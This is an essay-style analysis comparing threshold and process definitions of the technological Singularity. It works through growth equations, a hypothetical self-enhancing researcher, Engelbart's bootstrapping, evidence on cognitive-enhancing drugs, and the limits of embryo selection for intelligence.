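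To solve the equation, move everything involving *I* to one side, which gives *I*^(−*p*) d*I* = *c* d*t*, and integrate from *I* = 1 at time 0. The result is

*I*(*t*) = [1 + (1 − *p*)*ct*]^(1/(1 − *p*)),

except when *p* is exactly 1, where it is *I*(*t*) = e^(*ct*). After ten years:

- With *p* = 0.5, the formula becomes (1 + 0.05*t*)², so *I* = 1.5² = 2.25.
- With *p* = 1, *ct* = 1, so *I* = e ≈ 2.72.
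- With *p* = 2, the formula becomes 1/(1 − 0.1*t*). This is 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and at ten years the denominator reaches zero and *I* diverges.

| Feedback | *I* after 5 years | *I* after 10 years | Time for the first, second and third doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* = 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 10, 20 and 40 years |
| *p* = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years |
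| *p* = 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 6.9 years each |
| *p* = 2 | 2.00 | No finite value | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years |

The last three rows describe a self whose gains help it to make further gains, so the process definition counts all three unless it specifies a speed. Sienicki and Sienicki write that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself", so deriving one requires a further assumption. In Yampolskiy's summary, the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If that capacity is the rate of improvement, his assumption corresponds to *p* = 1.

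It would also be hard to tell early on which row applied. After five years, the results for *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 1 differ by about 5%. After a hundred years, the result is 36 for *p* = 0.5 and about 22,000 for *p* = 1.

Yampolskiy expects the improvements of a truly recursive system to become more substantial over time, but whether gains are growing can depend on whether they are measured in absolute or percentage terms. With *p* = 0.5, intelligence rises by 0.10 in the first year and 0.15 in the tenth, while the percentage gain falls from about 10% to 7%.

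The equation has no special term for human-level intelligence. If that level is *h*, the curve passes through *h* as it does through every other value, without a jump or a bend, whether *h* is 1.5 or 40. Measuring intelligence in human units doesn't change this. If *J* = *I*/*h*, the equation for *J* has the same form, with *ch*^(*p* − 1) in place of *c*.

One can add human researchers to the model as a constant contribution *H*, so that growth is *c*(*H* + *I*)^*p*. The machines then contribute more than the researchers once *I* passes *H*. But the curve is still smooth at *I* = *H*, and *H* depends on the number of researchers as well as how clever they are.

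### What the definition has in its favour

The process definition applies the word "Singularity" to continuing self-improvement, the mechanism that was supposed to make the first superhuman mind important. People worry or get excited about such a mind mostly because of what it might do next. Good's ultraintelligent machine was important because it could design better machines. If a laboratory built one mind slightly above human level, and no one, including that mind, could ever improve on it, the laboratory would have gained the equivalent of one excellent researcher.

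A weakness of this argument is that such a mind could matter without improving itself. Its owners could run a million copies, which might transform science and the economy even if every copy stayed as intelligent as the first. The process definition would not count that transformation as a Singularity.

A disagreement between Jeff Hawkins and Vinge provides a better argument for the process definition. Hawkins, who founded the computer company Palm, gave his views in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008). He expected engineers to build machines more intelligent than humans, possibly quickly, but said "there will be no singularity, no runaway growth in intelligence". He argued that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially, and that there are always limits to that. Under the threshold definition, Hawkins was predicting the Singularity while denying it, and he and Vinge agreed.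 Their actual disagreement was about the process, specifically whether intelligence would go on to grow in a runaway way.

The process definition also needs no human standard, such as the median adult or the best specialist, because it compares a system with its own earlier versions. Sunehag's measure makes it easier to judge a system more intelligent than oneself, since people can count the steps a computer takes without following its reasoning. They would still need a way to decide whether two improvements were comparable, which is fairly easy for a faster algorithm but might be as hard as anything the threshold definition requires for a deeper understanding of economics.

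### Whether the process began with language

For thousands of years, people have used their minds to make better tools for thought. Writing let them keep more ideas than anyone could remember, and science gave them ways to test those ideas. Since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, computers have helped people build better computers. If all this counts, we have been living in the Singularity for thousands of years.

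Some writers come close to saying that the Singularity is already under way. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes it as a continuation of "recursive improvement processes" that already drive technology, and finds the same pattern in biological evolution. Kyle Munkittrick, writing in Discover, proposed re-imagining the Singularity as a "cybernetic process" in which people gradually augment their minds, and said that they had been doing so since the invention of language. But he also called the Singularity an event and said it will be the perfection of the interface between mind and computer, which is an end point.

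Yampolskiy's remark about unenhanced scientists suggests one answer, which is that the tools improved but the people did not. This works only if nothing outside the skull is part of the self. A person with pen and paper can do multiplications that she can't do in her head. If an implant that let her do the same would count as an enhancement, we would need a reason not to count pen and paper, and the definition doesn't give one, though there may be one.

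Sunehag's reply is stronger, because it holds even if the whole civilisation counts as the self being improved. He distinguishes recursive improvement from what he calls cumulative deepening, in which people reach ever harder results because they inherit the products of earlier work. His toy example is a program that reads a string of bits one at a time and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Starting from scratch, the answer for the first 100 bits takes 101 steps. If the program has saved its previous answer and its place in the string, it takes 2. Inheriting earlier work saves more steps as the string gets longer, but each new answer still takes 2.

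Civilisation may do worse than the toy example. Sunehag cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still speed up because more people join in and share what they find. But if comparable advances take more and more work, a civilisation fails the test for recursive gain, however impressive its results.

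That excludes much of modern industry, though probably not all of history. Writing, printing and the experimental method may each have made later advances easier for a while, and nobody knows how much work an average discovery took in ancient Sumer. A defender of the process definition could require a longer unbroken chain of gains, or could accept that a few brief episodes of recursive improvement happened in the past. Without some such condition, the objection succeeds, because the definition covers most of the history of thought if civilisation counts as the self that improves.

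Sunehag's test also excludes any future AI project whose progress accelerates only because its owners keep adding computing power. This is a drawback, because some people would want to call such acceleration the Singularity.

### Period or point

At the Singularity Institute's 2007 summit, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a talk called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". In the partial transcript by goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*, Brooks quotes the institute's one-line threshold definition, then objects to Hollywood's habit of adding one new thing to today's world. He said the world will already be very different by the time a general artificial intelligence appears. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, he added that people will also be changing, by building sensors and prosthetics into their bodies, so there will be no "us" for the machines to take over from.

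Brooks's period does not quite fit the process definition, because he expected "the usual economic and sociological forces" to drive the improvement, and his machines do not have to improve themselves. He describes a slow crossing of the human level, which is even harder to pinpoint because humans are changing too. In the same issue, Vinge responded to Brooks's suggestion that the Singularity might happen without our noticing. He wrote that there would be the most room to argue about whether it had happened if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being.

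The computer scientist Nick Szabo asked why the Singularity should be called a singularity if it is a period. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but it does not seriously weaken the process definition. The Industrial Revolution also took decades, and historians discuss it without agreeing on the year it began.

A forecast such as "by 2030" makes sense for an event, but a process that lasts fifty years doesn't happen in any particular year. It does have a beginning, the first round in which whatever is improving itself uses an earlier gain to make another. People who adopt the process definition should therefore ask whether the Singularity has begun. But the beginning may be unremarkable. In the growth model with *p* = 2, the first doubling of intelligence takes half of the time before the divergence.

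Erden answers a similar complaint about the word "singularity" by treating infinite acceleration as an idealisation. He says the word signifies "a critical threshold where rapid and fundamental shifts occur", similar to a phase transition. The process then has a point that fits the word, but only because Erden has added a threshold to it.

### Adding a minimum speed or a limit on human help

Erden's full definition requires a minimum speed. The singularity is a period in which major breakthroughs follow one another so quickly that they fundamentally change the human condition within a timeframe relevant to one person's life. This rules out the slow spread of writing. It also makes the definition depend on human beings again, this time through their lifespan. If medicine let people live for a thousand years, much slower progress would fit into one lifetime and could qualify.

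In the growth model, a minimum speed can give a date, but the date, and whether there is one, depends on how speed is measured. If intelligence must grow by at least 50% a year, only the process with *p* = 2 qualifies, after eight years, when *I* = 5. With *p* = 1 the growth rate stays at 10%, and with *p* = 0.5 it starts at 10% and falls. If intelligence must instead grow by at least 0.5 *units* a year, all three processes eventually qualify, after about 80 years with *p* = 0.5, 16 years with *p* = 1 and 5.5 years with *p* = 2.

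Excluding a process because it is slow is also somewhat arbitrary. A lineage that improved itself at every step and took three centuries to far surpass human intelligence would seem to have everything that interested Good except speed.

The other common addition is a limit on human help. Sienicki and Sienicki use "autonomous recursive self-improvement" to mean that AI systems do much of the work of generating, testing and implementing improvements "with limited human direction". Writing and science fail this condition because people direct all the work. But "much" and "limited" need numbers, and Sienicki and Sienicki recognise that one must specify the degree and location of human involvement. A 10% limit would separate a process that needs people for 11% of the work from a nearly identical one that needs them for 9%.

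The share of the work is also hard to define when human and machine work are measured in different units. Sunehag shows that the two can move in opposite directions. For example, one system might need 1,000 hours from researchers to make the next improvement, while its successor needs only 100 hours but a hundred times as much computation. The project has become more autonomous, even though each further improvement takes more computation. A limit on *human* help, taken literally, would also exclude a researcher who enhanced her own mind without assistance. The condition should instead limit outside help from any source. One way to combine the two definitions is to put the threshold where the process no longer needs a growing supply of outside help.

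The oldest threshold of this kind comes from von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines, which Yampolskiy quotes, as do Zhang and colleagues. He thought that a machine below a critical size can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that size can build machines as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". Living things, including bacteria, must already be above this threshold, since they reproduce and their descendants can evolve into more complex forms. It therefore lies far below human level. Zhang and colleagues suggest a counterpart for AI, in which the system must be able to form, consult and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever part of itself it is improving. No person has such a description of her own brain, so this threshold may well lie above human level.

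## A researcher who enhances her own intelligence

Suppose a neuroscientist designs a drug that improves her memory. Her better memory lets her notice a pattern across hundreds of old experiments, which leads her to an implant that improves her reasoning. She then uses her improved reasoning to look for a third enhancement. She does not have a complete description of her own brain, and she may not need one as long as she can find out by experiment what helps.

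Whether the researcher's case counts as a Singularity depends on how intelligent she is at the start and how long she keeps enhancing herself. For a definite answer, we can assume that "human level" means the level of the ablest living unenhanced person on a single overall scale, and that exceeding it by any margin is enough. For the process definition, we can assume that the "self" is the researcher alone, and that two rounds of enhancement, at any speed, count as continuing.

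| What she does | Threshold definition | Process definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhances once, stays below the ablest person, and stops | No | No |
| Repeats, but stays within the human range | No | Yes, from the second round |
| Repeats, and passes every living person | Yes, from the round in which she passes them | Yes, from the second round |
| Starts as the ablest person alive and makes a small gain | Yes, from the first gain | Only if she goes on to a second round |

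If she stops after one enhancement, her case doesn't meet the process definition, even if she uses her better memory to cure a disease, because only further gains in intelligence count. It would meet the definition if she published the drug's recipe and a colleague took the drug and found the next one, because her improvement would have helped to make another even though she had stopped.

A researcher who repeatedly enhances her own intelligence but stays within the human range is an awkward case for the process definition. She might begin as an average scientist and, after ten rounds, become a good one, without anyone outside her laboratory noticing. If a thousand researchers did the same, there would be a thousand such processes, and anyone speaking of *the* Singularity would have to say which one they meant. The threshold definition avoids this problem with the word "first". Her improvement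 works in the same way as Good's intelligence explosion and differs only in how far it goes, which a defender of the process definition could give as a reason to count it. But Good's conclusion was about how far the improvement would go.

The threshold definition is hard to apply to a researcher who was already the most intelligent person alive, because even a slight first gain takes her past the previous human maximum. The highest level of human intelligence also rises without technology whenever someone grows up to surpass everyone alive, and those increases may well be larger than hers. This seems a good reason to require a minimum margin. A stricter standard, under which she had to beat the best specialist in every ability, would probably also exclude her after a small gain, because someone else is surely better at chess or negotiating.

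### The arithmetic of rounds

Let the first enhancement add 10 points to her intelligence, and let each later one add *r* times as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 10*r*, 10*r*² and so on. To add up *n* of them, call the total *S*. Multiplying every gain by *r* gives *rS*, which has the same terms except that it lacks the opening 10 and has an extra 10*r*^*n* at the end. Subtracting one from the other leaves *S* − *rS* = 10 − 10*r*^*n*, so

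*S* = 10(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*),

or simply 10*n* when *r* is 1. If *r* is less than 1, then *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero, and the total can never exceed 10/(1 − *r*).

These points are illustrative and are not IQ points. IQ scores are based on rank. Test designers set the average at 100 and convert a person's rank into a score, so 130 means being ahead of about 98% of people. Going from 100 to 110 may not take the same increase in ability as going from 150 to 160, so it makes little sense to add up gains in IQ. The sums require a scale on which ten points always stand for the same increase, and nobody has one. The number of people also limits how high an IQ ranking can go. With about eight billion people alive, coming first corresponds to an IQ of roughly 195, and a score of 259 would mean being rarer than one in 10²⁵.

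Now suppose that the ablest living person is 60 points above her when she starts.

| *r* | Total after ten rounds | Limit on the total | Round in which she passes everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20.0 (just under 20) | 20 | Never |
| 0.9 | 65 | 100 | 9th |
| 1 | 100 | None | 7th |
| 1.1 | 159 | None | 5th |

In every row, she meets the process definition from the second round, provided she uses her earlier gains. If each round takes five years, the second round ends in year 10. She passes everyone in year 25 with *r* = 1.1 and in year 45 with *r* = 0.9, so the dates for the Singularity under the two definitions are at least 15 and 35 years apart, respectively. With *r* = 0.5, she never meets the threshold definition but continues to meet the process definition, even though by the tenth round she is gaining only a fiftieth of a point.

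She can become the most intelligent person who has ever lived even if each gain is smaller than the last. Her total gain approaches 10/(1 − *r*), which is more than 60 if *r* is above about 0.83, so she would pass everyone after enough rounds. Gains that grow each round can still come slowly. If the first round took a year and each later round took twice as long as the one before, ten rounds would take 1,023 years, even with *r* = 1.1.

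We also can't tell from the ratio whether she is using her gains to make further ones. Suppose she takes a series of ready-made drugs, strongest first, each nine-tenths as strong as the last. Her *r* is 0.9, but the later drugs would have worked just as well without the earlier ones. Now suppose that being smarter lets her find improvements 1.2 times as large as she otherwise would, but the best improvements still available are only half the size of the previous ones. Her *r* is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and her total will never exceed 25, yet she is using each gain to make the next. The process definition counts this second case but not the first. One could tell the two cases apart by comparing her with an unenhanced colleague who has the same laboratory and data.

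Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue for Good's hypothesis. For the researcher, these returns are the further intelligence she gains by using her added intelligence to enhance herself again. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected a process turned on itself either to flatline or to "FOOM", his word for a very fast runaway, and thought it extremely unlikely to look like ordinary human progress. If *r* is constant, he is right in the long run, since only an *r* of almost exactly 1 gives steady gains. But a human life may have room for only about ten rounds. After ten rounds, an *r* of 0.95 gives 80 points and an *r* of 1.05 gives 126. After fifty, the totals are about 185 and 2,090.

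### Engelbart's attempt with tools

The nearest historical case is a plan by the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. This definition covers better software and working methods as well as better brains. His earlier report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), has a section on whom to augment first and another on a "basic regenerative feature".

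According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart called the resulting strategy bootstrapping. A research team would develop new tools and ways of working, then immediately use them to get better at developing the next ones. The institute says he considered this his most important achievement, ahead of any of his inventions.

In 2008 Robin Hanson suggested that Engelbart would have been a good candidate for taking over the world through compound interest on tools that make tools. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, replied that the compounding was too weak. Cutting and pasting is far easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the labour of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and the writer doesn't notice the brain doing that work. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour went into using the typewriter, an expected improvement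 of 20% would really be 2%. Inventing better tools depends on the same unnoticed work, so the tools helped least with the activity that had to improve for the cycle to continue.

Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the question was whether a boost led to further boosts, not how large any single boost was. He gave the example of an optimising compiler, which Yampolskiy later used too, and imagined a 50% boost leading to one of 10% and then one of 1%. In the terms used above, *r* is 0.2 and then 0.1.

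He also argued that Engelbart's group was too small a part of the world. If a laboratory makes 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. The other 99% comes from chip makers, electricity companies and everyone else, whom the laboratory can't improve.

The Engelbart Institute, which exists to promote Engelbart's work, is much more favourable. It credits his small team with perhaps more breakthrough innovation than any such laboratory before or since. This claim is compatible with Yudkowsky's, because a gifted team can invent a great deal without its inventions making it much better at inventing. Neither side measured how much the team's inventions improved its ability to invent. Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper.

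Calling a case "insufficiently recursive" means judging that its *r* was too low, but the bare process definition sets no minimum for *r*. If the self includes the team and its tools, and their general ability to solve problems improved, then Engelbart's laboratory was a Singularity for as long as each set of tools helped a little with the next. Few people would accept that. Requiring *r* to be at least 1 would exclude the laboratory, but it would also exclude the neuroscientist with *r* = 0.9, who ends up far more intelligent than anyone else alive.

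Yudkowsky thought that no software yet developed could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain directly. The researcher does rewire her brain, so his point about hidden labour counts much less against her than against Engelbart. His point about outsiders still applies, because she needs scanners, electrodes and other people's papers. If others do 99% of the work behind each enhancement, her own improvement hardly affects when the next one arrives, and neuroscience as a whole is a better candidate for the "self" in self-improvement.

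### What existing enhancers do

The drugs people already take to think better have small effects. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. They expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the average score on the drug minus the average score on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

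| Drug | Overall effect | Abilities with a clear improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating of working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| D-amphetamine | No reliable effect | None |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 moves an average person from ahead of 50% of the placebo group to ahead of 58%. The participants were mostly in their twenties, and the analysis used results from a single dose or the first day of a course, so it doesn't show what years of use would do. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support users' belief in these drugs. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* reports the result of one later test.

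Caffeine does about as well or better, though the tests and people differed. *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance in populations aged 20 years and younger*, which pools 14 studies, reports an overall effect of 0.41, with 0.55 for attention but only 0.21 for accuracy. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* reports 0.54 for complex thinking in military personnel who had lost sleep. That figure mostly reflects caffeine restoring performance lost to tiredness, which isn't enhancement in the sense that matters here.

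None of these studies measured whether a drug makes people better at discovering better drugs, so they give no value for *r*. It is probably low. If a pill made the neuroscientist 2% more productive at research, she would finish a ten-year search for the next enhancement only about ten weeks sooner.

Coffee is also a problem for the threshold definition. It is a technology, so if a cup raised the ablest person's overall score by even a fraction of a point, a definition without a minimum margin would date the Singularity to the first time that happened, possibly centuries ago. Evidence on other drugs partly answers this objection. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that modafinil and methylphenidate seem to help weak performers more than strong ones, and that modafinil may even impair creative and flexible thinking.

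An experiment by Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), reported in *Not so smart?*, supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave people methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, then asked them to solve the knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent more time and tried more steps, but the value they packed fell. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those below average tended to rise above it. Chance alone would tend to shrink the gap between good and bad performers, but wouldn't normally reverse it. Bowman and colleagues attribute the reversal to people searching more randomly.

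A stimulant might well make the ablest person alive worse at hard problems. But averages can't rule out that coffee has at some point helped an outstanding thinker think slightly better for a few hours. To exclude such cases, a threshold definition needs a minimum margin, and probably also a requirement that the gain last longer than a few hours.

### Whether the change could look ordinary from inside

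Vinge expected intelligence amplification to be the easier route because researchers could build on the human brain without first understanding what it is. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) added that amplification could let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. This might not slow anything down, but it would allow some thought and control.

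In a later talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) reported that many enthusiasts find amplification a comforting path, because to someone becoming smarter and smarter, the Singularity "might be as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions". He doubted that abrupt, extreme amplification would be especially safe, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", though he allowed that it could proceed gradually. The 2005 notes also include a friend's warning that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary baggage, which machines designed from scratch might lack.

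The neuroscientist would certainly find her own progress easier to follow than her neighbours would. But if predicting a mind's moves requires being at its level, as Yudkowsky argued using the example of Deep Blue, she can't fully predict what she will think after the next enhancement. If each gain is half the previous one (*r* = 0.5), the gap between her present and next selves soon becomes negligible, but with *r* = 1.1 it widens from 10 points to about 24 by the tenth round. She could probably still follow her own progress if the steps were small and she had time to get used to each one, which fits Vinge's preference for gradual change.

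If a Singularity is defined by unpredictability, it can exist for one observer and not for another, just as a ship can be over the horizon for people on the shore but not for the people on board. The threshold and process definitions don't depend on the observer. The researcher and her neighbours would get the same answer to whether she is above the most able unenhanced person, which is the threshold test, and to whether she used one gain to make the next, which is the process test, however ordinary each step felt to her.

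Speed, however, depends on whose time is used to measure it. In a comment on the Engelbart post, Yudkowsky observed that humanity is in a FOOM relative to the rest of the biosphere, although it doesn't seem ridiculously fast to us, and he suggested reserving the word for things that go very fast "relative to *you*". A process definition with a minimum speed would therefore need to specify whose time it uses, or the same case could count for one observer and not for another. If the neuroscientist's enhancements also made her think ten times faster, her neighbours could see her intelligence double in one calendar year and call it an explosion, while for her it would be ten years of steady work.

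## A child engineered for intelligence

Suppose geneticists edit the genome of an embryo, and the girl who grows from it becomes smarter than anyone before her. She takes up the violin, likes it better than anything else, and plays in an orchestra until she retires. She never does research, tries to improve her own mind, or helps make another mind.

If "human level" again means the ablest living unenhanced person on a single overall scale, and any margin is enough, the violinist crosses the threshold. Technology has produced an intelligence above human level, and the threshold definition doesn't depend on how she uses it. Her case doesn't meet the process definition, because nobody used the gain in intelligence to produce another. The geneticists who made the improvement were ordinary people, and making her didn't make them any more intelligent.

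The first verdict sounds absurd to anyone who expects the Singularity to be noticeable, since she has changed nothing in the world except one orchestra. A defender could reply that the definition dates an event and doesn't measure its importance. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds and was useless as transport, but people still date powered flight from it. This reply works only if the event leads to something comparable to the airline industry, which the definition doesn't require.

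Definitions restricted to machines don't count the violinist. *Singularity crisis ahead?*, from the Genetic Literacy Project, defines the singularity as the moment when superintelligent machines begin to act against human interests. It reports that the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen hopes children bred for intelligence will be clever enough to stop this. Under this definition, the violinist could therefore be a defence against the singularity, although she could count as the Singularity itself under Vinge's, which includes biological routes.

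### The natural genius

Suppose a second girl has the same genome by chance and grows up equally intelligent. By the threshold definition, only the engineered girl can count as a case of the Singularity.

The Nobel laureate Hans Bethe thought that John von Neumann's brain "indicated that he was from another species", as the physicist Stephen Hsu reports in Nautilus. If a Singularity only required an intelligence greater than any before it, von Neumann might count as one, and so might anyone else who was the most intelligent person up to their time, starting in the Stone Age. The definition excludes these natural geniuses because it requires the intelligence to be "produced by technology".

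The comparison with *unenhanced* humans partly has the same effect, because a natural genius only raises the human level. But it also makes the date of the Singularity depend on unrelated births. If the engineered girl is only as intelligent as a natural genius, she crosses the threshold if she grows up a few years before the genius, but not if she grows up a few years after. A large minimum margin would make such accidents unlikely.

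A better reason to treat the two girls differently is that geneticists who know how to make one such girl can probably make ten thousand, while the parents of a natural genius can't repeat her by having more children. But this reason is about what could happen next, which the threshold definition was supposed to leave out.

"Produced" also needs a careful definition. A child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), with no selection or editing, owes her existence to technology but not her intelligence. Parents who choose the best of ten embryos don't change any genes, and might have conceived the same child without help. It is more useful to ask how intelligent the parents' child would have been without the technology. The violinist might have been average without the edits, while parents who selected an embryo would probably otherwise have had a different child, a little less intelligent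 on average.

If a child's family was already exceptional, a small gain from engineering might be enough to take her past the human record. A careful threshold definition therefore needs to set a minimum both for how far the new mind exceeds humans and for how much of its ability comes from the technology.

### Conception, birth or the first record

The threshold definition requires a moment, but the violinist's life has several candidates. One is at conception or shortly afterwards, when her edited genome first exists. But an embryo has no intelligence, and how much it will have depends on environment and chance as well as its genome. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates that even if genetic scores and the parents' own abilities captured everything heritable about IQ, the 95% range for a child would extend 13 to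 19 points either side of the prediction.

Birth is no better as the date she crosses the threshold, because a newborn is less capable than almost any adult at almost every task. Children's IQ scores can't supply the date either, since they compare a child with others of her own age. At six, the girl might have the highest score ever recorded for her age and still reason less well than a competent engineer.

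If intelligence means what a mind can do, the child crosses the threshold when she first outperforms the most capable adult, perhaps in her late teens. Wang, Liu and Dougherty take intelligence to mean how fast a mind learns, and by that definition she might cross it before she can read.

Her career never leads her to study mathematics, so she never outperforms a mathematician, and on her record alone she might never cross the threshold. It seems fairer to count what she could do with some training. But if training can include twenty years of growing up, this risks moving the date she crosses the threshold back to her birth. One solution is to count only what she could do with instruction once her brain has developed. She would then cross the threshold when a year or two of study would be enough to put her ahead of everyone.

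That date comes nearly two decades after the embryo is edited, so anyone forecasting this kind of Singularity should say whether they are predicting when the edit will happen or when the resulting child will be an adult.

### What embryo selection can do

Nobody has engineered a child for intelligence. The closest existing practice is embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA of one or a few cells from each embryo, and implants the embryo with the best *polygenic score*. This score adds up the effects of many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlated with the trait in a large study.

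Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, concluded that selection might have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, with larger effects accumulating over several generations. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add an average of 11.5 IQ points, compared with implanting one at random. They assumed that IQ among a couple's potential children has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.539 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.539 × 7.5 is about 11.5. The estimate also assumes that the clinic can tell which embryo is best.

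Karavani and colleagues estimated how much IQ could be gained by selecting embryos with an existing genetic score for cognitive ability. The score came from a study of about 235,000 people and explained 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability in a separate group of 919 young Greek men. The researchers paired genomes from this group at random, simulated the resulting embryos, and picked the one with the highest score. The average gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the typical yield of an IVF cycle.

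Their model also shows why this is so much less than 11.5. If a score explains a share *R* of the variation in IQ, its variance in the population is 15²*R*. Half of that variance lies between families, where it is no use for choosing among siblings, so the standard deviation of the scores within one family is 15√(*R*/2). This equals 7.5 only if *R* is 0.5. Shulman and Bostrom's figure therefore corresponds to a score that explains half of all the variation in IQ. With *R* = 0.043, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. Multiplying these standard deviations by the average position of the best of 5, 10 or 100 draws gives:

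| Share of IQ variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Better genetic scores increase the gain from embryo selection more than extra embryos do, because the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. Going from ten embryos to a thousand multiplies it by only about √3, or 1.7.

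How good the scores can become is uncertain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, puts the upper limit at a gain of 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, assuming that common single-letter differences in DNA explain about a third of the variation in intelligence. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at about 6 points.

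The result for any one child can also differ widely from these averages. Karavani and colleagues consider parents of average IQ who use a genetic score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ to choose among ten embryos. Their child would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also looked at height in 28 large families with grown children. In most of these families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest, even though scores for height explain more than five times as much variation as scores for IQ.

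Clinics can already buy such tests. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, reports that providers offer them to help parents choose embryos deemed "healthy" or "intelligent", and urges policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases. Fertility clinics don't offer the screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, according to the 2026 review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Most of the data come from models rather than children, as *Foretelling the Future* noted in 2025.

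Research published in 2026 on screening for disease gives reason to expect less than the models predict. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, states that polygenic scores work less well among relatives than in the general population. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that one cause is that a score can pick up families that do well for social reasons, which doesn't help compare two embryos from the same family.

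The other reason is that the chosen embryo may not survive. *PEStimate*, a tool for predicting the results of screening, is the first to allow for failed implantation, and its developers found that earlier models had overestimated the reduction in risk. Estimates of gains in intelligence must also be too high if they ignore failed implantation. With Shulman and Bostrom's standard deviation, the best of ten embryos is on average 11.5 points above the mean, but if it fails, the second best is only 7.5 points above.

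A single round of selection therefore can't bring the child of average parents close to the threshold. Even the full 11.5 points would put her ahead of only about 78% of people. The geneticists would need extensive editing or many rounds of selection to produce a child smarter than anyone before her.

Hsu favours editing. He estimates "very roughly" that improving all the thousands of relevant places in the genome at once would add about 100 standard deviations, for an IQ of over 1,000. An IQ that high has no meaning as a ranking among people. The estimate also adds up small effects that researchers measured in ordinary people, and nobody knows whether they would still add up in a genome so unlike any that has existed. Editing a gene can also have side effects. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes mice that learned better after scientists gave them extra copies of one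 gene, but were also more sensitive to pain.

### Many generations without a mind

Repeated selection could produce large gains using only variants that people already have. The method, iterated embryo selection, goes back to 2009, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). (MIRI is the former Singularity Institute.) It has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
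2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

At 10 points a round and two rounds a year, the laboratory would gain 100 points (again illustrative, not IQ points) in five years, before anyone in the series had been born. The real total would be smaller, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and scores based on today's people become less reliable as the embryos become less like them. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that avoiding inbreeding would require either many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful genes.

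Nobody can yet engineer a child for intelligence. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* names deriving sperm and eggs from stem cells as the main obstacle to the method, but suggests that it could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, mentions the even larger possibility that genetic technologies could produce a population whose *average* member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

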